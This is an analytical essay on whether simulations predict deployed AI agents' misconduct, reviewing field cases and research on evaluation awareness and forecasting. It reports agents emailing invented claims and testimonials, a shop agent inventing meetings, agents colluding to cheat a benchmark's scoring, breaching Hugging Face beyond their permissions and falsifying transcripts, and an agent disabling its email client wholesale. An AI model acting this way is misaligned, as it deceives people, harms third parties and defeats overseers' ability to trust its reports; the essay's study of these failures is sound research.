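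AI Village gives each agent a computer, internet access and a place in a group chat. The non-profit Sage runs the Village through its AI Digest project and sets the agents a new goal every one to three weeks. Some goals involve the public directly. According to AI Digest's *Village blog*, the agents have raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people together in a park. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer, calls the Village a field site rather than a controlled experiment.

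The clearest conflict arose when agents had to promote their own work. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in 2025. They were promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and later a daily puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody.

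One false claim grew as it passed between agents. The charity Heifer International turned down the benefits tool in separate replies to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the rejection it received, and its memory file contained both that rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim, but it later wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

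The agents seem to have influenced one another here, but they also made false claims without a misleading colleague. In the puzzle emails, Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers already used the game, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from them. Sonnet 4.5's mistake therefore better explains why the agents kept citing Heifer than why they made false claims at all.

Most of the agents began the puzzle campaign truthfully and started inventing things after five to ten emails. This delay makes it harder to compare models. Tekofsky tentatively calls Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent in the Village, partly because all seven of its emails were truthful, but some of the Claude agents might have looked just as honest if they had stopped at seven. GPT-5 also sent only seven, but it invented endorsements.

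Tekofsky examined 16 models that ran for dozens to hundreds of hours and found no case in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then lied. When Sonnet 3.7 made up user numbers, it wrote in its reasoning only that such figures would "demonstrate relevance". It may have been writing what a persuasive email usually contains without considering whether the numbers were true. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 announced without checking the result that the public had voted to keep it as leader, when nine of the 13 votes were against it.

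Even a truthful email can impose on its recipient. The software developer Simon Willison describes how an agent angered the programmer Rob Pike by sending him an unsolicited message thanking him for his contributions to computing. AI Digest has since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. The rule protects strangers, but it makes some goals harder to achieve. In a later fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, Kozobarich saw the agents put more work into proving that their donation links were genuine than into finding donors. The rule was one reason, though the agents also neglected options they still had.

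Kozobarich's account also shows why researchers can't rely on what agents remember. In a game with secret saboteurs, Sonnet 4.5 revealed its role in the group chat and then denied doing so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but other agents began to doubt the evidence, and the one that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. A researcher who interviewed the agents that evening would probably have come away with a false account of what happened.

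### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company that made the vending simulations, began Project Vend by putting Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on the messaging service Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that it had great difficulty refusing customers' requests.

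Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, then into applying other people's discounts to their orders. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic attributes this to Claudius's training as a helpful assistant. That is plausible, but it can't be the only cause, because Claudius also ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, when accepting would have pleased the customer and made money.

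For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and better business software, and added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash to keep Claudius disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this phase, suggests that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash.

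Cash was a poor check on Claudius because it ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. The two sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". One of the most helpful changes was requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The fall in discounts had several possible causes, including that customers had begun to tire of asking for them.

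Some of the shop's failures match those in the simulated business, but on generosity the two point in opposite directions.

| Behaviour | Simulated business | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Losing touch with the facts | Some runs broke down as the record grew long | Invented a payment account, a colleague and a meeting |
| Gullibility | Opus 4.8 coped badly with adversarial agents | Accepted a false claim about a vote and announced an employee as chief executive |
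| Unlawful deals | Price-fixing, sometimes after noting that it was illegal | Nearly signed a banned contract on onion prices; offered a wage below the legal minimum |
| Generosity to customers | Opus 5 refunded almost nothing | Too many discounts, gifts and refunds |
| Lies to suppliers | Several models invented rival offers | None reported |

The evidence for breakdowns in the simulation is weaker than the rest because it comes from a vendor's summary, IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs Project Vend testing autonomous AI agents*. In one breakdown at the real shop, Claudius claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand. It recovered after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke.

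The difference in generosity may come from the models, since the most ruthless simulated agents are newer than those in the shop. It may also come from the customers, since an agent can ignore a simulated customer's email asking for a refund, but Anthropic's employees argued, joked and came back the next day. The simulation's instructions also put more emphasis on maximising profit. Running one model in both settings with the same instructions would help separate these explanations.

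The real shop was also partly staged. Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, so the absence of reported lies to suppliers is weak evidence of how Claudius would treat an independent one. The customers weren't typical either, because many were trying to make the agent misbehave. But they could also correct it. Cash dropped the onion contract as soon as an employee mentioned the law against it, while the simulated agents had nobody to tell them to stop making unlawful deals.

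### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity. This is weak evidence about agents' values, because the agents may not have acted on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that the platform claimed, and that a security flaw allowed people to post as any of them.

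Li used the timing of posts to separate agents from their owners. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so regular posting suggests a schedule and irregular posting suggests that a person stepped in. His measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

He classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral episodes he traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

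The cut-offs probably miss many agents that act alone. Agents decide at each wake-up whether to post. If an agent does so with probability p, independently each time, its expected CoV is

√(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups would score about 0.71, in the unclear middle group, even if its owner never intervened. Interruptions affect the score even more. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours in early February, and one gap of that length would raise the score from 0 to about 1.5 for an agent with 20 posts at otherwise perfect four-hour intervals. The classification therefore depends heavily on how the analysis treats the shutdown.

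The shutdown also provided some support for Li's method. Owners had to log their agents back in by hand, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterward had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had more attentive owners. But timing didn't correlate with promotional language or other signs of human involvement in the posts. Li argues that these signs reflect a different kind of influence, though the lack of correlation could also mean that one of the two measures is poor.

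*When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files instructing their agents what to believe, how to talk and which topics to pursue. An agent can therefore post on schedule for weeks without human intervention and still express its owner's opinions, so regular timing doesn't establish that its values are its own.

The finding most relevant to value drift comes from *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month. It found that agents matched their declared personas only weakly, and less so the more they interacted. After one of their posts received many upvotes, agents posted more, and their content moved away from the persona. The agents may have been adapting to approval, but their owners may also have seen the post succeed and told them to write more like it. Researchers would need the private instructions as well as the posts to tell these explanations apart.

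*Form Without Function* (2026) reports that when Moltbook changed its instructions, strict limits altered agents' behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored gentle guidance. Posting volume and spam changed with the instructions, but a flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted, which suggests that these came from the models. Moltbook provides little evidence about how agents balance values, because an agent usually gave up nothing by abandoning its persona.

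### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two employees of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices to prepare it.

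Many agents had a task that was impossible to complete as instructed. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are unintentionally impossible in this way. An agent with such a task could accept failure or look for a way to cheat. Most of the agents in the attack were trying to learn how the test scored them so they could pass without a legitimate solution. They weren't permitted to access Hugging Face, and their reasoning often acknowledged this.

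Agents rarely stop because of that knowledge. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

The agents still respected some limits. One agent asked the group whether to email a researcher to request access to private data. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning an attempt to manipulate a person, and the first agent complied. The agent that objected used the same name as the one that had found the login details for Hugging Face, so the same agent apparently rejected an intrusion on one person's inbox while helping with a much more serious one on a company. Testing only one kind of restraint would have made this agent seem either more or less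 restrained than it was.

How willing the agents seem depends on which ones are counted. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours before the attack joined it. About 58% of the agents that used the message board during the week joined, as did at most about 3.5% of all the agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. The last figure doesn't show that the other agents were more law-abiding, because most of them took no part in the group's discussions and METR didn't study them.

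The 90% figure suggests strong peer influence but doesn't prove it. Agents often found the group while looking for a way to cheat, so they were probably more inclined to break rules than other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack also ran on one internal research model, and copies of a model may make the same choice without influencing each other. But participation rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent showed that access was possible. The group clearly spread information and opportunities, though it is less clear that it changed what the agents were willing to do.

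METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour supports this distinction. METR classed 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, 25 as following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers (an agent could have several motives). METR used AI agents to read the transcripts and produce these counts, which the investigators didn't check closely.

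Some agents also risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group. This is weak evidence of altruism, because recruiters deliberately approached agents that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One such agent reasoned that it had almost nothing to lose. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, so they may have treated requests from peers as legitimate instructions.

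In other groups, some agents may oppose what others are doing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Cheating spread suddenly, but some agents tried to counter it. If more of the Hugging Face agents had objected, the attack might have developed differently, but the two studies differ too much for a comparison to show why some agents object.

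The record of the incident is unusually large but incomplete. OpenAI limited the investigation to a short period, although its agents had exchanged unauthorised messages since May. It could also redact non-public information. METR says its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but it may have missed subtler ones. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, for much of their analysis.

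OpenAI emphasises in its technical report that the agents ran without the safeguards it uses for public products, and that it never intended to release the main model. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary deployed agents exceed their permissions, but better evidence that agents can do so on a large scale when they have impossible tasks, plenty of time and a way to communicate.

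### Real stakes without a comparison group

These cases counter a common objection to simulated towns, that designers invite misconduct by listing it as an available action. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents a tool for attacking Hugging Face, or the Village agents one for inventing endorsements. Real people also applied pressures that a designer might not think of, such as a campaign for tungsten cubes. The agents also did real harm, such as wasting an hour of a stranger's time or breaching a company's systems.

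In real settings, however, almost nothing stays constant. AI Digest, Anthropic and Moltbook all changed their agents' instructions partway through, and none kept a matched group of agents on the old instructions. Even the Hugging Face incident counts as one observation, not 700, because the agents shared information and mostly ran on the same model.

The number of uneventful runs is just as important, but none of the four cases comes with a count of comparable situations in which an agent faced the same conflict and behaved well. If n independent runs produce no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, so it takes about 3,000 runs without a violation to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. Companies that deploy agents may well have that many, but people tend to write about failures, such as the shop that sold cubes at a loss, rather than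 uneventful ones.

Researchers who stage requests to agents with real tools know how many attempts they made. In one of eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent had to protect confidential information but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its email client entirely, without properly checking that the information was gone. This made the agent less useful and may not have kept the information confidential. Repeating the request a hundred times, with and without a delete tool, would show whether the agent weighs usefulness and confidentiality badly or just lacked a better option.

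## What a simulation can and cannot show about deployed agents

The cases in the previous section involve real customers and victims but have no comparison group. Researchers can rerun a simulation and change one thing at a time, but the town, the money and usually the people are invented. How much that matters depends on what someone wants to conclude.

### Possible, caused or common

The weakest conclusion someone might draw from a simulation is that a behaviour is possible. A stronger one is that a particular factor causes the behaviour in the simulated world. The strongest is that deployed agents will show the behaviour at roughly a given rate.

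One run is enough to show that a behavior is possible, as long as the records are good. In the all-Claude town that Akkil and colleagues ran, the credit ledger shows that agents pleaded poverty while holding credits, and a hundred further runs without such a plea wouldn't change that. The finding applies only to that model with those instructions and tools, but it gives a company whose agents can ask each other for money a reason to check their claims against their balances. According to Live Science, the town's makers call it the best way to figure out how AI can behave in the real world, which is a fairly modest claim because of the word "can". However, a run without lies doesn't show that the agents can't lie.

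To show that a factor causes a behaviour, researchers have to vary that factor alone and repeat the runs. Saebo and colleagues did this with the comments in their coding tasks. GPT-5 mini was instructed to export raw data, and it broke that instruction only when it read comments in favour of privacy, so the comments caused the violations in that setting.

Even a well-controlled comparison can depend on an incidental choice of presentation, such as the persona format that Ye and colleagues varied. Besides the contrast between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 described earlier, they found a gap in cooperation between formats of about 77 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A researcher who tested only one model could therefore have reached very different conclusions about the format's effect, depending on the model.

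One suggestion is to separate changes to the simulation that matter to the claim from changes that shouldn't. If a result disappears when the agents have a different network of contacts, the claim needs a narrower scope, since real networks differ too. If it disappears when a paragraph becomes a list, the result is probably an artefact.

A claim about rates also depends on how often deployed agents get into the situation where they misbehave. Over all situations s,

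rate in deployment = Σ P(s) × P(behaviour | s)

A simulation can estimate how often agents misbehave in a given situation, but its designers choose how often that situation arises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents lie in 20% of the conversations in which they are short of money. If one deployed conversation in ten involves a shortage, lies told during shortages occur in 2% of all conversations. If only one in 10,000 does, the figure is 0.002%. A simulated town whose agents are always running out of energy can't show how often deployed agents face shortages.

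OpenAI has tried to forecast how often its chatbots will give bad replies after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the newer model. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate they later measured. The worst was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (getting credit without properly doing the task). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. So even a forecast based on real conversations can be wrong by a factor of about 20, and a simulated town has no real conversations to start from.

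### When an agent recognises the test

An agent may also behave differently because it realises it is in a simulation. Researchers call this realisation evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by having a model judge search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

Counting how often models spontaneously mention being evaluated is becoming a less reliable measure of their awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated 11.0% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, only 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Counting only spontaneous remarks would therefore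 suggest that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths. The question itself may have suggested the idea to the models, though, so the higher figures don't show what they had noticed while working.

Studies disagree about how much awareness changes behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues summarise several:

- Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered models towards or away from awareness of being tested. This changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models.
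- Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted reasoning about being evaluated into models' chains of thought, or removed it, and this changed how often the models acted covertly.
- Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models which mention being tested often behave more safely.
- Knecht and colleagues (2026) also inserted and removed such reasoning, in open-weight reasoning models, and found small effects on the answers at most.

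Aranguri and Bloom's correlation is the weakest evidence that spotting a test affects a model's behavior, because a more capable model might be better at spotting tests and also behave better for unrelated reasons. The experiments that edit a model's reasoning are more convincing, but their results conflict.

In a simulated town, as in the vending business, agents' awareness that they are in a simulation could make them behave better or worse. The absence of crime in the Claude town could be partly due to agents suspecting a safety test, and the arson in the mixed town partly due to agents thinking they were playing a game.

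Researchers can't yet reliably tell from a model's internal activity whether it has classified a prompt as an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity using three families of interpretability methods. None did consistently better than chance, although the model relied on conspicuous cues that should have made prediction easy.

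The sign was also unreliable on agent tasks. When the system prompt said that the interaction was an evaluation, the sign appeared in 94% of answers on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, but in only 6% on AgentHarm and 0.4% on Agentic Misalignment, the two benchmarks of agent tasks. The trained habit apparently didn't carry over to these tasks, so researchers still lack a reliable label for the settings that most resemble a town.

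An easier approach is to tell some towns that everything is simulated, tell others that the credits are worth real money, and tell the rest nothing. If the agents behave the same way in all three groups, awareness of the simulation probably explains little of their behavior. Researchers could also build the test from real records. Williams and colleagues found that their replayed conversations led to about as much evaluation awareness as real traffic, and far less than traditional safety tests.

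### Other differences from deployment

Most of the remaining differences could also bias a result in either direction.

| Difference | Why a simulation may show too much misconduct | Why it may show too little |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Dramatic roles and tool descriptions can invite it | A real employer may push harder for sales or speed |
| Tools | Deployed agents may lack the permissions to do harm | An agent on the open internet can do things that no designer listed |
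| Memory | Many deployed agents start each task afresh, so they can't build up grudges | Work records can pass on a predecessor's mistakes for longer than a run lasts |
| Compressed time | Conflicts follow each other without quiet weeks in between | The run may end before slow changes appear |
| Absent people | Nobody objects to an illegal plan | Nobody works hard to manipulate the agent |
| Absent stakes | An agent may treat harm as part of a game | Real money attracts people who want to exploit the agent |

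Researchers mostly don't know which effect is larger, but they can reduce some of the distortions. For example, reporting misconduct per opportunity instead of per day makes it matter less that a simulated year takes only a few days.

Another difference is that companies replace their models within months. This doesn't bias results in a predictable direction, because newer models are not always better behaved. For example, Andon Labs found no invented supplier offers in its tests of Claude Opus 4.8, but they returned with Fable 5.

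A misbehaviour rate can become outdated even if the model stays the same. For many kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues saw more variation during one ChatGPT model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI also updated the system prompts during this time, so the variation had several possible causes, but a single forecast for the model would have missed it whatever the cause.

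An agent's weights stay fixed during a simulation, so it can change only through its context (the text it reads on each turn), and an operator can undo such a change by clearing the agent's memory. If deployed agents start each morning with a clean memory, their bad habits will not last as long as they do in a two-week simulation.

A change in the weights is different because it affects every copy of the model at once and survives a memory wipe. Calculator hacking was a new behaviour that came with GPT-5.1's weights, so a long simulation of the previous model could not have revealed it. Simulations with fixed weights miss this kind of change, and their results are too optimistic whenever retraining makes a model worse.

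### Simulated people and tested agents

Social scientists have argued about validation for longer than AI safety researchers have, and several of their criticisms apply here. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers that use language-model agents to simulate human behaviour. In 22 of them, the main validation consisted only of subjective checks, such as asking whether the agents seem believable, and 15 of those used no other validation at all. Most of the 35 papers relied on a single run.

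Larooij and Törnberg's standard is operational validity, meaning that a simulation's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. The effect of a social media feed algorithm, for instance, depends mainly on when and how users react to each other. Researchers who compare these algorithms in simulations often check whether the agents' posts read like real ones, but realistic posts don't show that the reactions are realistic. Similarly, natural-sounding conversation in a simulated town is no evidence that its agents steal about as often as they would elsewhere.

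They also doubt that language models solve the older problems of simulated societies. A simulation can be convincing because it is realistic and carefully calibrated, or because it is simple enough for everyone to see why the result occurs. Simulations with language models are complex and hard to calibrate.

Their review covers only simulations of people and leaves out papers about agents completing tasks. The two kinds of study need different evidence. Researchers who use a language model to stand in for a person can check the results against data about people. Atif and colleagues could tell that moderate personas were disappearing from their population only because they could compare it with the expected number from the World Values Survey. If the study is about the agent itself, its results have to be compared with what the same agent does once a company deploys it.

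Some flaws in how language models simulate people are useful findings about how the models behave as agents. In one game, each of two players picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. Language models almost always choose 19 or 20, while people vary much more and have a median of 17. This makes the models poor substitutes for people, but a company that wants its agents to bid against each other would benefit from knowing that they will probably all choose one of the same two numbers.

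*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known defence of the method, lists five problems: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please the user, human-looking results from non-human reasoning, and poor generalisation to new situations. The paper treats all five as tractable and cites some impressive successes. In one study, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects across 70 experiments, after an adjustment for measurement error. In another, agents based on interviews with 1,052 people predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

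These successes involve individual responses and average effects. They don't show that a model can predict what happens when ten agents react to each other for two weeks. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend the method only for pilot and exploratory studies.

The critics and defenders therefore disagree less about current practice than the titles of their papers suggest. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) likewise accepts simulations for exploration and serious games but calls for more evidence when they are used to explain or predict. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a review by Wu and colleagues in which most of the studies that measured variation found less of it in simulations than in human populations. In such cases, Wu and colleagues propose limiting claims to qualitative patterns in the group as a whole.

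Ye and colleagues answer two further objections. The first is that every empirical method is sensitive to the researcher's choices. They agree, but point out that other fields have routine ways of dealing with this, such as repeating an analysis under many reasonable assumptions. The second is that thorough checks require too many resources. They reply that a study needs many checks if it advises on policy but few if it only generates hypotheses. That seems right, although it leaves small laboratories unable to support the claims that attract the most attention.

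*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) describes the mistake of validating the agents and assuming that this validates the simulation. This mistake is especially easy to make in a test of Claude or Gemini, because the agent is real even though its neighbours, its job and its reasons to steal are invented.

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* tested a whole simulation by comparing thirty simulated months on a technology forum with thirty real ones. The simulation matched the real forum on unique users, new threads and daily active users, but it had more comments, longer threads and higher average toxicity. The researchers link some of these differences to the agents' lack of memory. The mismatch in toxicity matters most for a study of conduct, because toxicity is the measure closest to values. The criterion for a match was also generous,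 since it required only that the 99% confidence intervals overlap, which is more likely when the data are noisier.

### A projected 42% fall

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that among agents that work together for a long time, task success is 42% lower in drifted systems (50.6%) than in stable ones (87.3%). Rath did not measure this drop in deployed agents, though someone who sees the number in a summary could easily think so.

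Rath's "projected" figure comes from 847 simulated workflows. The simulated systems follow the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and synthetic labels determine which answers count as correct. The paper reports no logs from deployed agents, and it is unclear whether a language model produced any of the simulated agents' work. The result therefore shows what follows from Rath's modelling assumptions. The p-values below 0.001 don't change this, because any difference built into a simulation's assumptions can become statistically significant if the simulation is large enough.

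The comparison has problems even as a projection. Rath compares systems that score below 0.70 on a stability index with those that score above 0.85. The index includes how often humans have to intervene and how often the agents agree, so sorting by it tends to put systems with more interventions and conflicts in the drifted group. Task success is not part of the index, but the 42% describes the gap between the least and most stable systems, not the effect on a typical one. If half the systems drifted and the other half were unaffected, average success would fall by about 18 percentage points, half the 37-point gap between the groups.

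The limitations section makes confusion more likely because it describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services, with observation windows of up to 18 months. But only 289 of the 847 workflows concern financial analysis, and the 18 months are simulated too. The paper is still a reasonable source of hypotheses, for example that agents drift less if their prompts keep including examples of their early work. These hypotheses would need testing on real agents before a company could rely on them.

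### Should regulators certify models in mixed company?

Akkil and colleagues argue that safety certificates based on testing models in isolation are incomplete at best. They propose testing models in "representative population mixtures" instead.

A test with one agent can't reveal collusion, retaliation or a rumour that grows as it spreads. The Grok agents committed fewer offences in the mixed town, which is some evidence that the other agents around them influence their behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face also depended on agents sharing what they had found.

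The difficulty is the word "representative". Nobody has shown which mixtures are representative, and Akkil and colleagues don't explain how a regulator would find out. If only the number of agents per model matters, there are 286 ways to fill a town of ten from four models:

C(10 + 4 − 1, 10) = C(13, 10) = 286

Akkil and colleagues tested one mixture of models. Ten agents, each running one of ten models, could form 92,378 different mixtures. Varying the agents' roles, tools and patterns of contact multiplies that number, and every new model changes the options.

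A mixed test could also give false reassurance. If a model behaves better among calm neighbours, as Grok may have done, its developer has a reason to choose calm neighbours for the test. A model could also fail because another company's agent burned down its house. A certificate issued to one company would therefore describe the behaviour of the whole group.

The proposal is more practical for closed systems. A company that runs 200 agents on two models in its own warehouse knows its mixture and can test it. For agents that meet strangers on the internet, it may be better to test a few demanding mixtures instead of a representative one. A regulator could test a model among copies of itself, among scripted agents that cheat, and among scripted agents that ask for help with something forbidden. The regulator would then list the conditions and the worst result on the certificate, without implying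 that the model is safe among all kinds of agents.

### How to find out whether simulations predict anything

Researchers could settle much of this by making forecasts from a simulation and checking them against deployment logs. The OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues is a good starting point, but its main forecasts concern single chatbot replies and exclude traffic from the coding product Codex and the interface developers use to build agents. A study of long-running agents might work as follows.

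Suppose a software company runs agents for 40 online shops. In each shop, one agent answers customers, another buys stock and a third manages the budget. The agents must balance the shop's revenue against honesty towards its customers.

1. The researchers choose about ten behaviours that code can check against the order records, such as refusing a refund that the shop's policy grants or claiming that a product is out of stock when it isn't.
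2. They build a simulation with the same model version, instructions, tools and memory as the real shops. They draw its customer requests at random from earlier logs, so that each situation comes up about as often as in reality.
3. They run many simulated quarters and register a forecast with a range for each behaviour. An outside body holds the forecasts.
4. They register two rival forecasts. One comes from a short test, in which an agent answers the same requests one at a time, with no history and no colleagues. The other simply assumes that last quarter's rate will continue.
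5. After three months, they apply the same code to the real logs and score all the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues describe errors with a factor that treats overestimates and underestimates alike:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

With invented numbers, and an actual rate of 40 wrongly refused refunds per 10,000 conversations, the scores might look like this:

| Forecast | Predicted rate per 10,000 | Error |
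|---|---|---|
| Long simulation | 60 | 1.5 |
| Short test | 10 | 4.0 |
| Last quarter's rate | 50 | 1.25 |

Here the long simulation is much more accurate than the short test, so the agents' history and colleagues seem to matter. But it is less accurate than assuming that nothing will change. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 had the same problem. They were more accurate than using the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate overall. Where behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were more accurate in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 elsewhere.

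The study should therefore include a change, such as a new model or new instructions. If the company already plans one, it could introduce it in 20 randomly chosen shops first. A simulation could be most useful here, because last quarter's rate can't be used to predict the effect of the change. Comparing the randomly chosen shops with the others would also show whether the simulation predicts that effect correctly, testing its causal claims as well as its rates. The unit of analysis would be the shop, not the agent.

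When a forecast fails, the researchers should find out why, perhaps by rerunning the simulation with the requests customers actually made during the three months. If the error disappears, the simulation had the wrong mix of situations. If it remains, something about the simulated shop is unrealistic. OpenAI's largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that responded differently. With a perfect environment, its worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A simulated shop has to imitate far more than a single chatbot reply, so its errors could easily be larger.

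Some behaviours are too rare for this design to measure. If each shop has 5,000 conversations in the quarter, a lie that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would turn up about twice across all 40 shops, which is too few to score a forecast. Rare disasters would still require stress tests that don't estimate rates.

If the long simulation predicted the rates of most behaviours more accurately than the short test, and did better than the old rates in the shops where something had changed, companies would have a reason to pay for weeks of simulated trading before they release an agent. If it did no better than the short test, long simulations could still reveal behaviours that nobody had thought to look for, but companies shouldn't use them to estimate how often those behaviours will occur.
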